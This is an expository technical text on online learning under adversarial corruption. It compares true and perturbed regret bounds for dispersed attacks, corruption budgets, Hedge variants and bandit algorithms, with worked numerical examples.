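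Jumps in the loss functions can make learning impossible. Suppose an adversary starts with the interval from 0 to 1. In each round it tosses a coin to decide which side of the interval's midpoint gets loss 1 and which gets loss 0, then keeps the half with loss 0 as the next interval. Any learner has an expected loss of T/2 over T rounds, while the actions in the final interval have no loss, so the expected regret is T/2. This "halving adversary" works like the one in the threshold game, but it doesn't need to alter inputs. Balcan, Dick and Sharma (2019), in *Learning piecewise Lipschitz functions in changing environments*, note that linear regret is unavoidable in the worst case, even for losses that are constant between jumps.

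### Dispersion

The halving adversary wins by placing its jumps close together. After seven rounds its interval is less than 0.01 wide, so in a game of 10,000 rounds at least 9,993 jumps lie within 0.01 of the best action. A learner that misses the best action by 0.01 may be on the wrong side of nearly all the jumps.

Dispersion rules this out. A sequence of losses is β-dispersed if, for every radius ε of at least T^(−β), the expected number of losses that jump inside the most crowded ball of radius ε is at most of order εT, ignoring logarithmic factors. In one dimension, such a ball is an interval of length 2ε. At the smallest radius, ε = T^(−β), the condition allows about T^(1−β) such losses.

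| β | Radius, T = 10,000 | Jumps allowed, T = 10,000 | Radius, T = 1,000,000 | Jumps allowed, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 31,600 |
| 1/2 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 3/4 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.00003 | 32 |

A larger β is a stronger condition. For any β, the jumps inside one ball may lie arbitrarily close together. This improves on an earlier analysis, which allowed only one jump near any point. Balcan, Dick and Vitercik construct a sequence in which about √T jumps almost coincide. The earlier analysis gives a useless regret bound of T for this sequence, while theirs gives a bound of order √T.

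Dispersion usually comes from randomness. Suppose the visitors' bids are independent and each has a probability density of at most κ. An interval of width w then contains at most κwT bids on average, though the most crowded interval will contain somewhat more. *Sharp Root Anti-Concentration via Projective Incidence and Ordered Root Laws* (2026) restates the result that the expected excess is of order √(T log(TK)) for losses with up to K jumps each. For 10,000 rounds and one jump per loss, this is about 300, ignoring the constant. Since √T is no larger than εT when ε is at least T^(−1/2), the losses are β-dispersed with β = 1/2. According to Balcan, Dick and Sharma, β is typically at least 1/2 in problems of practical interest.

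Dispersion is sufficient for sublinear regret but not necessary. If every loss is 0 below 0.5 and 1 above it, the losses are not dispersed because they all jump at the same point, yet any sensible learner soon settles below 0.5.

### The exponential forecaster

The algorithm is Hedge with a weight for every point in the region, under the name of the exponential forecaster. It starts with a weight function w₁, usually the same everywhere, and repeats four steps:

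1. Add up the weights over the whole region by computing the integral W_t = ∫ w_t(x) dx.
2. Draw x_t at random with density w_t(x)/W_t.
3. Suffer the loss and observe l̃_t(x) for every x.
4. Multiply the weight of each x by exp(−η l̃_t(x)).

If the perturbed losses are piecewise L-Lipschitz and β-dispersed, the expected perturbed regret satisfies

R̃ ≤ ηT + log(1/Z)/η + order (L + 1)T^(1−β),

where Z is the share of the initial weight that lies within T^(−β) of the best action x̃*.

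The first term is the regret from a high learning rate, which makes the learner react too strongly to individual losses. The second is the regret from finding the right neighbourhood, with log(1/Z) replacing the log N that appears for a finite list of actions. The third arises because the learner targets the neighbourhood of x̃* rather than x̃* itself. An action T^(−β) away from x̃* loses at most L T^(−β) more than x̃* in each round where the loss has no jump nearby, or at most L T^(1−β) more in total. In each of the remaining rounds, of which there are about T^(1−β), it may lose up to 1 more.

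For the shop, with T = 10,000, β = 1/2 and equal initial weights, the neighbourhood is 0.02 wide, so Z = 0.02 and log(1/Z) is about 3.9. With η = 0.02, the first two terms are about 198 each, and the third is about 200, ignoring logarithms and constants. The total is about 596, or 0.06 per round. (The sharper analysis behind Hedge's usual bound would reduce the first two terms from a combined 396 to 140.) For a million rounds, the same calculation gives about 0.007 per round.

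The proof tracks the total weight W_t. If the learner's expected loss in a round is high, most of its weight is on actions that do badly in that round, so the total weight falls sharply. A large total loss over T rounds therefore leaves little weight at the end. But the final weight is at least that of the neighbourhood of x̃*, which starts with a share Z of the weight and contains only actions that lose not much more than x̃* does. Combining these upper and lower limits on the final weight gives the bound.

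The number of parameters, d, affects the first two terms through Z. A small ball takes up a tiny share of a high-dimensional region, and log(1/Z) grows in proportion to d. With ten parameters instead of one, and the same ratio between the two radii, the first two terms grow from 396 to about 1,250. Balcan and colleagues reduce these terms by learning the initial weights from earlier tasks of the same kind, which is the "learning to learn" in their title. If past months show that the best price lies in an interval 0.1 wide, the shop can put all its initial weight there. Then Z = 0.2, and the two terms add up to 254. The dispersion term does not change, and Balcan and colleagues prove that no choice of initial weights can remove it.

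The algorithm has to sample from a weight function that gains new jumps in every round. This is easy in one dimension, but in d dimensions the number of separate pieces after t rounds can grow as t^d, which is a trillion for three parameters and 10,000 rounds. *Efficient Online Proportional Sampling with Applications to Smoothed Online Learning* (Mirfakhar, Balcan and Beyhaghi, 2026) gives a method that avoids listing the pieces when their boundaries are parallel to the axes and have some randomness in their positions. The method takes time of order d t^((d+1)/2) per round, or about 300 million steps in the same example.

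### Dispersed attacks

None of this yet concerns the true loss, which the forecaster never observes. For that, Balcan and colleagues restrict where the adversary may attack.

Suppose the fault in the shop's system lowers every bid by 0.02, so a visitor who would have bid 0.60 now bids 0.58. The fault changes nothing at prices up to 0.58, where the visitor still buys, or above 0.60, where they would never have bought. At prices in between, the shop loses a sale and its loss rises from about 0.41 to 1. This increase is large, but it occurs at only 2% of the possible prices.

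An attack a_t is δ-bounded if it is zero outside some ball of radius δ. Here the ball has its centre at 0.59 and δ = 0.01. A sequence of attacks is β_a-dispersed if the centres obey the same rule as the jumps did, so that for every ε of at least T^(−β_a), no ball of radius ε is expected to contain more than order εT centres. (The formula printed in the paper counts only attacks with exactly the same centre. The proof uses all the centres in a ball, which is evidently what the definition should count.)

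If the perturbed losses are β-dispersed and the attacks are both β_a-dispersed and T^(−β_a)-bounded, the forecaster's expected true regret satisfies

R ≤ ηT + log(1/Z)/η + order (L + 1)T^(1−min(β, β_a)).

This is the bound for R̃ with β replaced by the smaller of β and β_a. If β_a is at least β, the two bounds are of the same order. If β = 1/2 and β_a = 1/4, then for T = 10,000 the last term is on the order of 1,000 instead of 100.

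### Two routes to the bound

The published proof starts from an exact equation,

R = R̃ − Σ a_t(x_t) + Σ a_t(x̃*) + [Σ l_t(x̃*) − Σ l_t(x*)],

which follows from the definitions of the two regrets. The attacks never lower a loss, so the term −Σ a_t(x_t) is zero or negative, and the proof drops it. That leaves two terms to bound. The first is the loss the adversary added to x̃*. An attack can reach x̃* only if its centre lies within T^(−β_a) of it, and dispersion allows only about T^(1−β_a) such attacks, each of which adds at most 1.

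The term in square brackets is the true loss of x̃* in excess of that of x*. Balcan and colleagues observe that the two actions coincide unless some attack reaches x*, and they apply dispersion again, this time around x*. Their argument is very brief at this point, and it doesn't explain why a few attacks on x* could not lead to a much worse x̃*. The reason is that x̃* has the lowest total perturbed loss, so

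Σ l_t(x̃*) ≤ Σ l̃_t(x̃*) ≤ Σ l̃_t(x*) = Σ l_t(x*) + Σ a_t(x*).

The excess is therefore at most the loss that the adversary added to x*.

There is a shorter route. When attacks only add loss, the inequality that converts perturbed regret into true regret becomes

R ≤ R̃ + Σ a_t(x*),

so it is enough to count the attacks that reach x*. For T = 10,000 and β_a = 1/2, each attack has a radius of at most 0.01, and at most about 100 attacks have centres that close to x*, ignoring logarithms. True regret is then at most about 100 more than perturbed regret. The published route counts attacks around both x* and x̃* and gives 200.

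The shorter argument also works for any learner, because it doesn't rely on any property of the forecaster. If a learner with bandit feedback has low perturbed regret, its true regret is at most about 100 higher. The argument extends to a learner competing with a comparator that changes its action during the game. The plain forecaster can have linear regret against a comparator that switches only once, so Balcan, Dick and Sharma modify it by returning a little weight to every action after each round. Against a comparator that uses s actions in turn, dispersed attacks add at most about 100 × s to the modified forecaster's true regret.

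The faulty shop shows how much dispersion can help. Suppose the true bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best price is 0.50 on the true losses and 0.49 on the perturbed ones. About 200 of the 10,000 attacks affect the price 0.50 (the earlier figure of 100 ignored a constant factor), and each adds 0.50 to its loss, for a total of 100. The corruption budget C is about 5,000, because each attack changes the loss of some price by nearly the whole bid. A bound on R − R̃ based on C would therefore be 50 times as large as the one based on dispersion.

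Even 100 is too high here. The attacks also add 98 to the loss of a shop that always charges 0.49, and the full inequality subtracts that amount. The shop's true regret is about 1.

### How good the bounds are

Balcan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the dispersion terms. For perturbed regret, they use the halving adversary for about T^(1−β) rounds and place the jumps of the other rounds where they don't affect the argument. The sequence remains β-dispersed because only about T^(1−β) jumps are close together. With T = 10,000 and β = 1/2, any learner loses about 50 of the roughly 100 halving rounds, while the best action loses none.

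For true regret, the new case is when β_a is smaller than β. The adversary first halves an interval for T^(1−β) rounds without attacking, which leaves a tiny interval I. It then continues halving for about T^(1−β_a) more rounds, but sets the perturbed loss to 0 throughout I to hide the halving. The learner's true regret grows by about 1/2 in each of these later rounds, so it is of order T^(1−β_a).

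This construction violates the paper's own assumptions. The halving losses equal 1 on part of I, so setting the perturbed loss to 0 there requires an attack that lowers the loss, but the definition of a_t allows only values between 0 and 1. Balcan and colleagues kept both the definition and this step in the published NeurIPS version. The construction seems to have a second gap, because the halving losses differ between the two sides of I. Setting the perturbed losses to 0 only inside I therefore moves each jump to an edge of the interval, and the jumps still cluster.

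The lower bound itself is correct, since a simpler example gives the same bound using attacks that only add loss. Let T = 10,000 and β_a = 1/2, and let the adversary secretly pick an interval of width 0.02 at random. In 100 of the rounds, the true loss is 0 inside the interval and 1 outside it, and the attack adds 1 inside. In the other 9,900 rounds, every action has loss 0. In every round, the perturbed loss is the same for all actions, so it has no jumps and every learner has R̃ = 0. The perturbed losses also contain no information about the interval, so in each of the 100 rounds a learner has about a 2% chance of choosing an action inside it, and its expected true regret is about 98. The general version uses T^(1−β_a) attacks on one small ball.

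### Attacks that lower the loss

A fault that raised bids by 0.02 would lower the shop's losses instead. Neither proof of the upper bound would then work, because both drop the term −Σ a_t(x_t), which is positive when the adversary lowers the loss of the learner's own actions. Dispersion doesn't limit this term, because it restricts only the number of attacks near any fixed point, and the learner can move from point to point and meet new attacks at each.

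For example, suppose the true loss of action x is 0.5 − 0.1x in every round, so the best action is 1. In round t, the adversary lowers the loss to 0 within 0.01 of the point t/T. The centres move steadily from 0 to 1, so they are as dispersed as possible. A learner that detects the pattern can play x_t = t/T and always have a perturbed loss of 0. With T = 10,000, its perturbed regret is about −3,900, but its true regret is 500 and grows in proportion to T.

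Recovering the theorem for such attacks also requires a bound on the total loss that the adversary removes from the actions the learner takes. Such a bound follows if the adversary draws a new centre at random each round, with a density of at most κ and without knowing x_t. An attack of radius 0.01 then reaches the learner's action with probability at most 0.02κ, so over 10,000 rounds the attacks remove an expected total of at most 200κ.

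### How realistic dispersed attacks are

Earlier work on robust online learning usually limited the size of the perturbation. Balcan and colleagues instead limit where it can occur, so an attack may raise a loss from 0 to 1 and do so in every round. Their model is meant for data that is unreliable in small, scattered parts of the region. It suits accidental errors such as the shop's fault, whose effects are scattered because the visitors' bids are scattered.

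The dispersion condition suits deliberate attacks much less well. Someone who wants to mislead the learner will attack the best action repeatedly, which the condition rules out. The adversary in the 100-round example did this to A, and a bot that discredits one particular advertisement does the same. When the actions form a short list, all the attacks on one action have the same centre, so the condition allows only about T^(1−β_a) of them.

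Attacks on image classifiers are also hard to fit into the theory. If x* is the best CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench, the sum Σ a_t(x*) can reach about 2,000 in 10,000 rounds, but dispersion with β_a = 1/2 would allow only about 100.

An attack's shape can also prevent it from being δ-bounded for any small δ. Among linear classifiers with two weights, slightly altering an input affects those whose weights lie in a thin wedge from the origin to the edge of the region, and no small ball contains that wedge. The shorter proof requires only that few attacks reach x*, whatever their shape. Attacks that cluster elsewhere don't affect that step of the proof, although the jumps they create may raise R̃.

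The learner cannot check the condition from its own observations because it doesn't see the attacks or know x*. In the last lower-bound example, for instance, the perturbed losses look harmless.

### Smoothed adversaries

A more familiar way to weaken an adversary is to add random noise to its moves. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning*, define a smoothed adversary as one that chooses the worst possible move in each round, which random noise then shifts. They show that even exponentially small noise can make a problem with infinite Littlestone dimension learnable.

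Noise that small is enough because the forecaster's bound depends on its precision only through a logarithm. Suppose the noise spreads each jump evenly over a stretch of width 10^(−6). Then at most two of 10,000 jumps are expected to land within 10^(−10) of any fixed action. A forecaster that aims for this neighbourhood has log(1/Z) of about 22, compared with 3.9 for a neighbourhood 0.02 wide, so the first two terms of its bound rise only from 396 to about 945.

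The same noise does almost nothing to lower true regret. If the adversary aims an attack of radius 0.01 at x* and the noise moves it by at most a millionth, the attack still covers x* every time. To make attacks miss x* often, the noise has to be wide compared with the attack. With noise spread over a width of 0.1, a fifth of the attacks aimed at x* reach it, or 2,000 out of 10,000. With noise spread over the whole interval from 0 to 1, about 200 do. Low true regret by this route therefore requires an adversary that can barely aim, although very slight noise is enough for low perturbed regret.

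Balcan, Dick and Vitercik prove that smoothed jumps are dispersed with high probability, but dispersion doesn't require the adversary to be random. In some of their applications, the jumps are dispersed for every input the adversary chooses, because the algorithm the learner is tuning makes its own random choices. This argument doesn't apply to the centres of attacks, because the adversary chooses them.

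### Experiments and later work

In their experiments, Balcan and colleagues tune a clustering algorithm and a rule for packing a knapsack, and measure the benefit of learning the initial weights. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, learned weights raised clustering accuracy after one round from 88.67% to 89.65% of the best achievable. None of the experiments includes an attack to test robustness, so only the theory supports the bound on true regret.

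More recent research on dispersion has mostly focused on algorithm tuning. It includes the sampling method of Mirfakhar and colleagues and *Algorithm Configuration for Structured Pfaffian Settings* (2024), which addresses how to verify dispersion for losses with more complicated boundaries between their pieces. Verification is often the hard part even without an adversary. *Online Optimization of Piecewise-Lipschitz Functions with Applications to Data-Driven Algorithm Design* (Balcan, Pegden and Sharma, 2026) poses a set of open problems about when sublinear regret is possible for such losses.

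## How far apart the two regrets can be under a corruption budget

The two regrets differ by at most 2C, where C is the corruption budget, whether or not the attacks are dispersed, so the choice between them seems unimportant. Lykouris and colleagues define regret on corrupted rewards and remark, for this reason, that their guarantee also covers uncorrupted rewards. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* similarly concludes that its two candidate definitions have the same bounds up to constant factors.

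But 2C may be much larger than the regret. When the true losses are random, a learner can keep its perturbed regret far below C, while no learner can guarantee true regret of lower order than C.

### Random losses with a corruption budget

In the model that Amir and colleagues study, the true losses in every round come independently from one fixed probability distribution. Action x has mean true loss μ(x), x* is now the action with the lowest mean, and the gap Δ is the difference between the lowest mean and the second lowest. Each round has three steps:

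1. The true losses l_t(x) arrive at random.
2. The adversary sees them and replaces them with perturbed losses l̃_t(x), which also lie between 0 and 1.
3. The learner picks an action, suffers its true loss, and observes the perturbed losses of all the actions.

The adversary knows the learner's actions from earlier rounds, but not its action in the current round. The learner knows neither Δ nor C.

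Pseudo-regret uses these means:

Σ [μ(x_t) − μ(x*)].

A learner that always plays x* has zero pseudo-regret, even if another action ends up with a lower total loss by chance. Let R be the expected pseudo-regret.

Without corruption, the gap Δ lets the learner identify the best action after about log N/Δ² rounds, because by then that action's lead is too large to be due to chance. Each earlier mistake adds about Δ to the regret, so the regret is of order log N/Δ, however long the game lasts. With N = 10 and Δ = 0.1, that means about 230 rounds and a regret of 23, ignoring constants. By comparison, Hedge's general bound for a million rounds is 1,073.

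### True regret grows in proportion to C

Amir and colleagues prove that Hedge with a learning rate of √(log N / t) in round t has a true regret of order

log N/Δ + C.

The proof is short if the learner knows Δ and uses a fixed learning rate η = Δ/2. It starts from a version of Hedge's bound that depends on the squares of the losses:

Σ_t Σ_x p_t(x) [l̃_t(x) − l̃_t(x*)] ≤ log N/η + η Σ_t Σ_x p_t(x) l̃_t(x)².

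Subtracting the same number from every action's loss does not change Hedge's probabilities, so we can subtract l̃_t(x*) in each round. The squares on the right then become [l̃_t(x) − l̃_t(x*)]². The square is 0 for x* and at most 1 for any other action, whose mean loss is at least Δ above that of x*. So the square is always at most [μ(x) − μ(x*)]/Δ, however the adversary perturbs the losses, and the expected sum of the squares is at most R/Δ.

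The left side is at least R − 2C on average, by the usual comparison of the two regrets. Hence

R ≤ log N/η + 2C + (η/Δ) R.

With η = Δ/2 the last term is R/2. Moving it to the left and doubling both sides gives

R ≤ 4 log N/Δ + 4C.

For N = 10, Δ = 0.1 and C = 1,000, the bound is 92 + 4,000.

When the learner doesn't know Δ, the falling learning rate adds terms that depend on how evenly the learner spreads its probabilities. Amir and colleagues bound these terms using R too, which gives R ≤ 109 log N/Δ + 2C + (15/16)R. Solving for R gives a bound of 1,744 log N/Δ + 32C, or about 72,000 in the example. The theorem is useful for understanding how regret grows with C, but the bound is too large to be a practical guarantee.

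No algorithm can avoid the term C. Suppose two actions have true losses of 0 and 1, assigned at random, and the adversary reports a loss of 0 for both in the first C rounds. The learner can only guess, so its expected true loss in those rounds is C/2. Its perturbed regret over these rounds is zero because both actions have the same reported loss.

The same attack works when the gap is small. Suppose one of ten actions, chosen at random, always has a loss of 0.45 and the other nine have 0.55. An adversary that reports 0.5 for all ten uses 0.05 units of its budget per round, so a budget of C = 1,000 lasts 20,000 rounds. Any learner picks a wrong action in 90% of those rounds on average and loses an extra 0.1 each time. Its true regret is therefore 1,800 on average, while its perturbed regret is 0. This difference is close to the largest possible, 2C = 2,000.

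### Two ways of lowering the learning rate

Hedge can lower its learning rate in two ways, and corruption makes the difference between them large. The version that Amir and colleagues recommend belongs to a family of algorithms known as follow-the-regularised-leader. It applies the current rate to all past losses:

p_t(x) ∝ exp(−η_t Σ_{s<t} l̃_s(x)).

The other version belongs to the mirror descent family, and in it each loss keeps the rate from the round in which it arrived:

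p_t(x) ∝ exp(−Σ_{s<t} η_s l̃_s(x)).

The two versions are identical if the learning rate is fixed. If the rate falls over time, mirror descent permanently gives more weight to early losses. This does little harm when the data are clean, and Amir and colleagues prove that both versions then have regret that does not grow with T. But an adversary can exploit the extra weight on early losses by attacking in the early rounds.

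Suppose two actions have a gap of 0.1, and in the first 1,000 rounds the adversary reports a loss of 1 for the better action and 0 for the other. The better action's total reported loss is then 1,000 higher. Under follow-the-regularised-leader, each clean round reduces this difference by about 0.1, so the totals are equal after 10,000 clean rounds, and the learner's true regret by then is about 1,100. Under mirror descent with rates proportional to 1/√t, the false losses have a combined weight of about 2√1,000 ≈ 63, and clean round t offsets only 0.1/√t of that. The weighted totals are equal around round 121,000, when the true regret is about 12,100.

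In general, mirror descent's regret under this attack is at least of order C/Δ, unless the learner has useful advance knowledge of C and Δ or the regret is exponentially large in √C. Amir and colleagues also simulated the attack with gaps from 0.05 to 0.4. Mirror descent had the lower regret without corruption but a much higher regret with corruption.

### Perturbed regret grows with the square root of C

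Ito analyses the same falling-rate version of Hedge, with a slightly different constant in the rate, and proves that its perturbed regret is of order

log N/Δ + √(C log N/Δ).

The proof adapts an idea from Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, who noticed that regret can limit itself. Let M be the expected number of mistakes, meaning rounds in which the learner picks an action other than x*. Each mistake costs at least Δ in mean true loss, so R ≥ ΔM. Since perturbed regret is at most 2C lower,

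R̃ ≥ ΔM − 2C.

A learner that makes many mistakes must therefore have high perturbed regret, except to the extent that the corruption lowers it. Zimmert and Seldin call this a self-bounding constraint.

The argument also needs an upper bound that depends on M. Some versions of Hedge set the learning rate according to the variance of the losses under the learner's probabilities. This variance is small when the learner puts nearly all its probability on x*, so its regret then grows slowly. For these versions, R̃ is at most about √(A M), where A is a constant multiple of log N.

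Together the two inequalities give ΔM ≤ √(A M) + 2C. Because √(A M) is at most (A/Δ + ΔM)/2, it follows that

M ≤ A/Δ² + 4C/Δ.

Putting this back into the upper bound gives

R̃ ≤ √(A M) ≤ A/Δ + 2√(A C/Δ).

Ito combines the same two inequalities in one step, using an adjustable multiplier. In both versions of the argument, corruption can cause on the order of C/Δ mistakes, but perturbed regret grows only with the square root of the number of mistakes.

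The bound cannot be of lower order, and Ito proves this with an adversary that makes the gap smaller without removing it. If the perturbed gap were zero, mistakes would cost nothing on the perturbed losses. If it stayed at Δ, the learner would soon find the best action. The adversary does the most damage with a gap in between,

Δ′ = √(Δ log N / C),

which it maintains for about C/Δ rounds. With N = 10, Δ = 0.1 and C = 1,000, the perturbed gap is about 0.015 for 10,000 rounds. That is roughly how long any learner needs to detect a gap of this size, so the budget runs out just as the learner is finding the best action.

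A learner that is still guessing at random by then has made about 9,000 mistakes. Each mistake adds 0.015 to its perturbed loss and 0.1 to its true loss, so its perturbed regret is about 137 and its true regret is 900.

The table gives both orders of growth for ten actions and Δ = 0.1, without constants.

| C | True regret: log N/Δ + C | Perturbed regret: log N/Δ + √(C log N/Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 23 |
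| 10 | 33 | 38 |
| 100 | 123 | 71 |
| 1,000 | 1,023 | 175 |
| 10,000 | 10,023 | 503 |

Constants reduce the difference. For C = 1,000, Ito's bound for a version of Hedge with variance-based learning rates is about 1,235 (using 2C in the self-bounding constraint), compared with 4,092 for Amir and colleagues' bound with a known gap. Hedge's ordinary bound, with a learning rate tuned to T, is below 1,235 until T reaches about 1.3 million. Even without constants, Ito's bound improves on the ordinary √(T log N) rate only if T is larger than C/Δ, which is 10,000 here.

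### Which result implies the other

Ito's bound implies Amir and colleagues', but theirs does not imply Ito's. Adding 2C to Ito's bound gives

R ≤ log N/Δ + √(C log N/Δ) + 2C,

again ignoring constants in the first two terms. The square root is the geometric mean of C and log N/Δ, so it is at most their average, and the whole expression is of order log N/Δ + C. Starting instead from Amir and colleagues' bound and adding 2C gives a perturbed regret of order log N/Δ + C, or about 3,000 in the example when C = 1,000. The true order is 175.

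The 2C rule is therefore harmless for bounding true regret, because any such bound must contain a multiple of C anyway. Applied to perturbed regret, it gives a much looser bound than the learner can achieve. It can also hide differences between algorithms. Ito describes the square-root bound as the first theoretical evidence that Hedge resists corruption better than follow-the-leader, which always picks the action with the lowest total past loss.

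### Bandit feedback

Research on budgeted corruption began with bandit feedback, where early false observations can be even more harmful. A standard bandit algorithm, active arm elimination, tries the actions in turn and permanently drops any that looks clearly worse than another. An adversary can make it drop the best action by corrupting on the order of log T rounds, and the algorithm cannot correct the mistake because it never tries that action again.

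Lykouris and colleagues run about log T copies of this algorithm side by side and choose copy j with probability 2^(−j) in each round. A copy used in only one round out of C encounters an expected corruption of at most about 1, so its conclusions are reliable. When a slow copy, meaning one chosen less often, drops an action, all the faster copies must drop it too. However, a fast copy may play a bad action many times before a slow one corrects it. If all the inferior actions have the same gap Δ, the resulting bound on perturbed regret multiplies C by about N²/Δ, ignoring logarithms.

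Gupta and colleagues bound true regret instead, and their bound adds a term of order NC. Their algorithm, BARBAR, never permanently drops an action. It divides the game into epochs of increasing length and plays each action about 1/(estimated gap)² times per epoch, estimating the gap only from the previous epoch's data, so old corruption loses its influence. The factor N arises because an adversary that corrupts a whole epoch can make all N actions look equally good in the next. They show that their algorithm can have regret of order NC, and they leave open whether another algorithm could achieve order C.

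Zimmert and Seldin's Tsallis-INF uses the same general method as Hedge, but an action's probability falls as the inverse square of its estimated loss, measured from a suitable baseline, rather than exponentially. Its perturbed regret bound has the same form as Ito's, with N log T in place of log N. *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (2021) makes the logarithms smaller. Ito proves a lower bound of order N/Δ + √(CN/Δ) for bandits, and the Tsallis-INF bound matches it up to a factor of log T.

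The next table evaluates the four bounds for ten actions, with Δ = 0.1 for each of the nine inferior actions, C = 1,000 and T = 1,000,000. It again omits constants.

| Work | Regret | Order of the bound | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | Perturbed | N (NC + log T) log(NT)/Δ | 14.5 million |
| Gupta and colleagues | True | NC + N log²(NT)/Δ | 33,400 |
| Zimmert and Seldin | Perturbed | N log T/Δ + √(CN log T/Δ) | 2,400 |
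| *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* | Perturbed | As above, with smaller logarithms | 1,300 |

Where N multiplies 1/Δ in the formulas, the values use nine, the number of inferior actions. The first bound is larger than T, so it is uninformative here. The second and third bounds are for different regrets, but adding 2C to the third gives a bound of about 4,400 on true regret. This removes the factor N from Gupta and colleagues' corruption term, at least for expected regret. Their bound holds with high probability, which is a stronger kind of guarantee.

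The distinction between expected and high-probability guarantees also explains how two results that seem to conflict can both be true. Lykouris and colleagues prove that any algorithm with pseudo-regret of order log T/Δ on clean data must, for some corrupted input, have perturbed regret of order C with constant probability. Tsallis-INF has logarithmic regret on clean data, yet its bound grows only with √C. This bound is on the average regret, where runs with large negative regret can offset runs with large positive regret. An advertiser who plays the game only once may care more about the constant-probability result.

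### Convex losses

Ito asked whether the square-root dependence on C extends to convex losses over a region. *Accelerated Rates between Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization* answers yes for perturbed regret, provided the slope of the average loss changes smoothly. The regret is of order

Dσ√T + D√(GC),

plus a term that does not grow with T or C. Here D is the diameter of the region, G is the largest gradient length, σ measures the random noise in the gradients, and C is now the sum over rounds of the largest change to any gradient.

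The algorithm uses each gradient as its prediction of the next, and its regret depends on the square root of the sum of squared differences between successive gradients. Since no gradient is longer than G, a corruption of size c adds at most about 4Gc to that sum. Corruptions of total size C therefore add at most about 4GC to the sum, and at most on the order of √(GC) to the regret.

With D = G = 1, σ = 0.1, T = 10,000 and C = 1,000, the two terms are 10 and 32. Zhang and Cutkosky's bound on true regret is of order √T + C in the same units, which gives 1,100, but it also covers true losses that are not random.

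### Counting only the clean rounds

Gupta and colleagues also define a regret that excludes corrupted rounds, and it can differ from both of the others. Suppose two actions have losses of 0 and 1, and in each of 2,000 rounds the adversary swaps them with probability 1/2. It swaps them about 1,000 times, so C is about 1,000. Each action's observed loss is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a learner can do no better than guess. The table gives its expected regret against the truly better action.

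| Rounds | Regret on true losses | Regret on perturbed losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 clean | 500 | 500 |
| 1,000 swapped | 500 | −500 |
| All 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

On perturbed losses, the learner recovers in the swapped rounds everything it lost in the clean ones, because the better action does badly in the swapped rounds. If only clean rounds count, the regret is 500. A bound that grows more slowly than C is then impossible, as it is for true regret.

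*Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a regret of this third kind. In inverse optimisation, a learner recommends actions to an expert whose goal it doesn't know, and then sees what the expert chose. The paper gives the example of a medical resident who learns by watching an attending physician. Each treatment has d attributes, such as efficacy and cost, which the physician compares using weights the resident never sees. Regret is the total shortfall of the resident's recommendations, measured by the physician's weights.

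If the physician always chooses at least as well as the resident, the regret stays below a constant multiple of d, however many rounds there are. Cogentic, an AI system based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, found the proof. In the corrupted version, the physician sometimes chooses something worse than the resident's recommendation, by a total of at most C. Regret is negative on those rounds, so counting them would let the physician's errors cancel the resident's. Cai and colleagues therefore count only the loss "suffered on the rounds whose feedback was legitimate", and obtain a bound of order d + C.

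Their algorithm needs to know an upper limit on C in advance. Its steps shrink so fast that its estimate of the physician's weights can move only a limited total distance. If an adversary pushes the estimate far enough from the true weights, the algorithm can never return to them, even if all later feedback is honest, and its regret grows in proportion to T. Cai and colleagues leave open whether a learner can achieve regret of order d + C without knowing a limit on C.

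The algorithm in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* doesn't need such a limit, but it works only for certain sets of options, such as choosing a fixed number of items from a list. Each choice the agent makes shows that it values some items more than others, and the algorithm draws an arrow from the more valued item to the less valued one. Uncorrupted choices can never produce a cycle, so when a cycle appears, some choice must have been corrupted, and the algorithm starts again. Its regret is of order (C + 1) d log d, where C is the number of corrupted choices. Because the algorithm doesn't know C, each corruption may force it to discard everything it has learned.

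### When the choice of regret matters

For random losses with a gap, the choice between the two regrets makes little difference while C is below about log N/Δ, which is 23 in the example with ten actions, because both regrets then have bounds of the same order as without corruption. Above that level the totals diverge, but the averages may still be tiny. With C = 1,000 and a million rounds, the orders of growth correspond to about 0.001 per round for true regret and 0.0002 for perturbed regret. Someone who needs only a small average regret can use either, but someone who bears the loss from every mistake has reason to care about the difference.

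Once C reaches about ΔT/2, the adversary can hide the best action for the entire game. In the example with losses of 0.45 and 0.55, this takes a budget of 50,000 over a million rounds, or 5% of the maximum. Any learner then has an expected true regret of 90,000 and a perturbed regret of zero. With a smaller gap, the adversary needs less budget but also causes less true regret. If Δ = 0.01, a budget of 0.5% of the maximum is enough, and the expected true regret is 9,000.

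Attacks on image classifiers can reach C = T, far beyond this threshold, even when the changes to the images are faint. Hedge's bound on perturbed regret still holds against such an adversary, but a corruption budget alone cannot guarantee low true regret. Such a guarantee requires a different assumption about the errors, such as Resler and Mansour's that they are random and equally likely for every action.

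## What changes when the adversary acts after the learner's choice

The bounds based on a corruption budget assume that the adversary fixes its changes to every action's loss before it knows which action the learner will take. Many real adversaries can wait until they see the action, as when someone who fakes clicks sees which ad is on the page before deciding whether to click on it. An adversary with this advantage can mislead a standard bandit algorithm for almost the whole game by changing only a few observations.

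### The order of moves

In the models of Lykouris et al. and Gupta et al., as in that of Amir et al., the adversary moves first. It fixes a perturbed reward for every action before the learner draws its action at random.

In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) let the adversary act after the learner. The adversary sees the learner's action and its true reward, then chooses the reward the learner observes. Wang and colleagues use "corruption" for changes fixed before the learner's choice and "attack" for changes made after it. Other authors call the two kinds of adversary weak and strong.

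### A bandit with two arms

Suppose a bandit problem has two actions, usually called arms. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 in every round and arm 2 gives 0.5, so their true losses are 0 and 0.5. Whenever the learner pulls arm 1, the adversary cuts the observed reward to 0, which raises the observed loss from 0 to 1.

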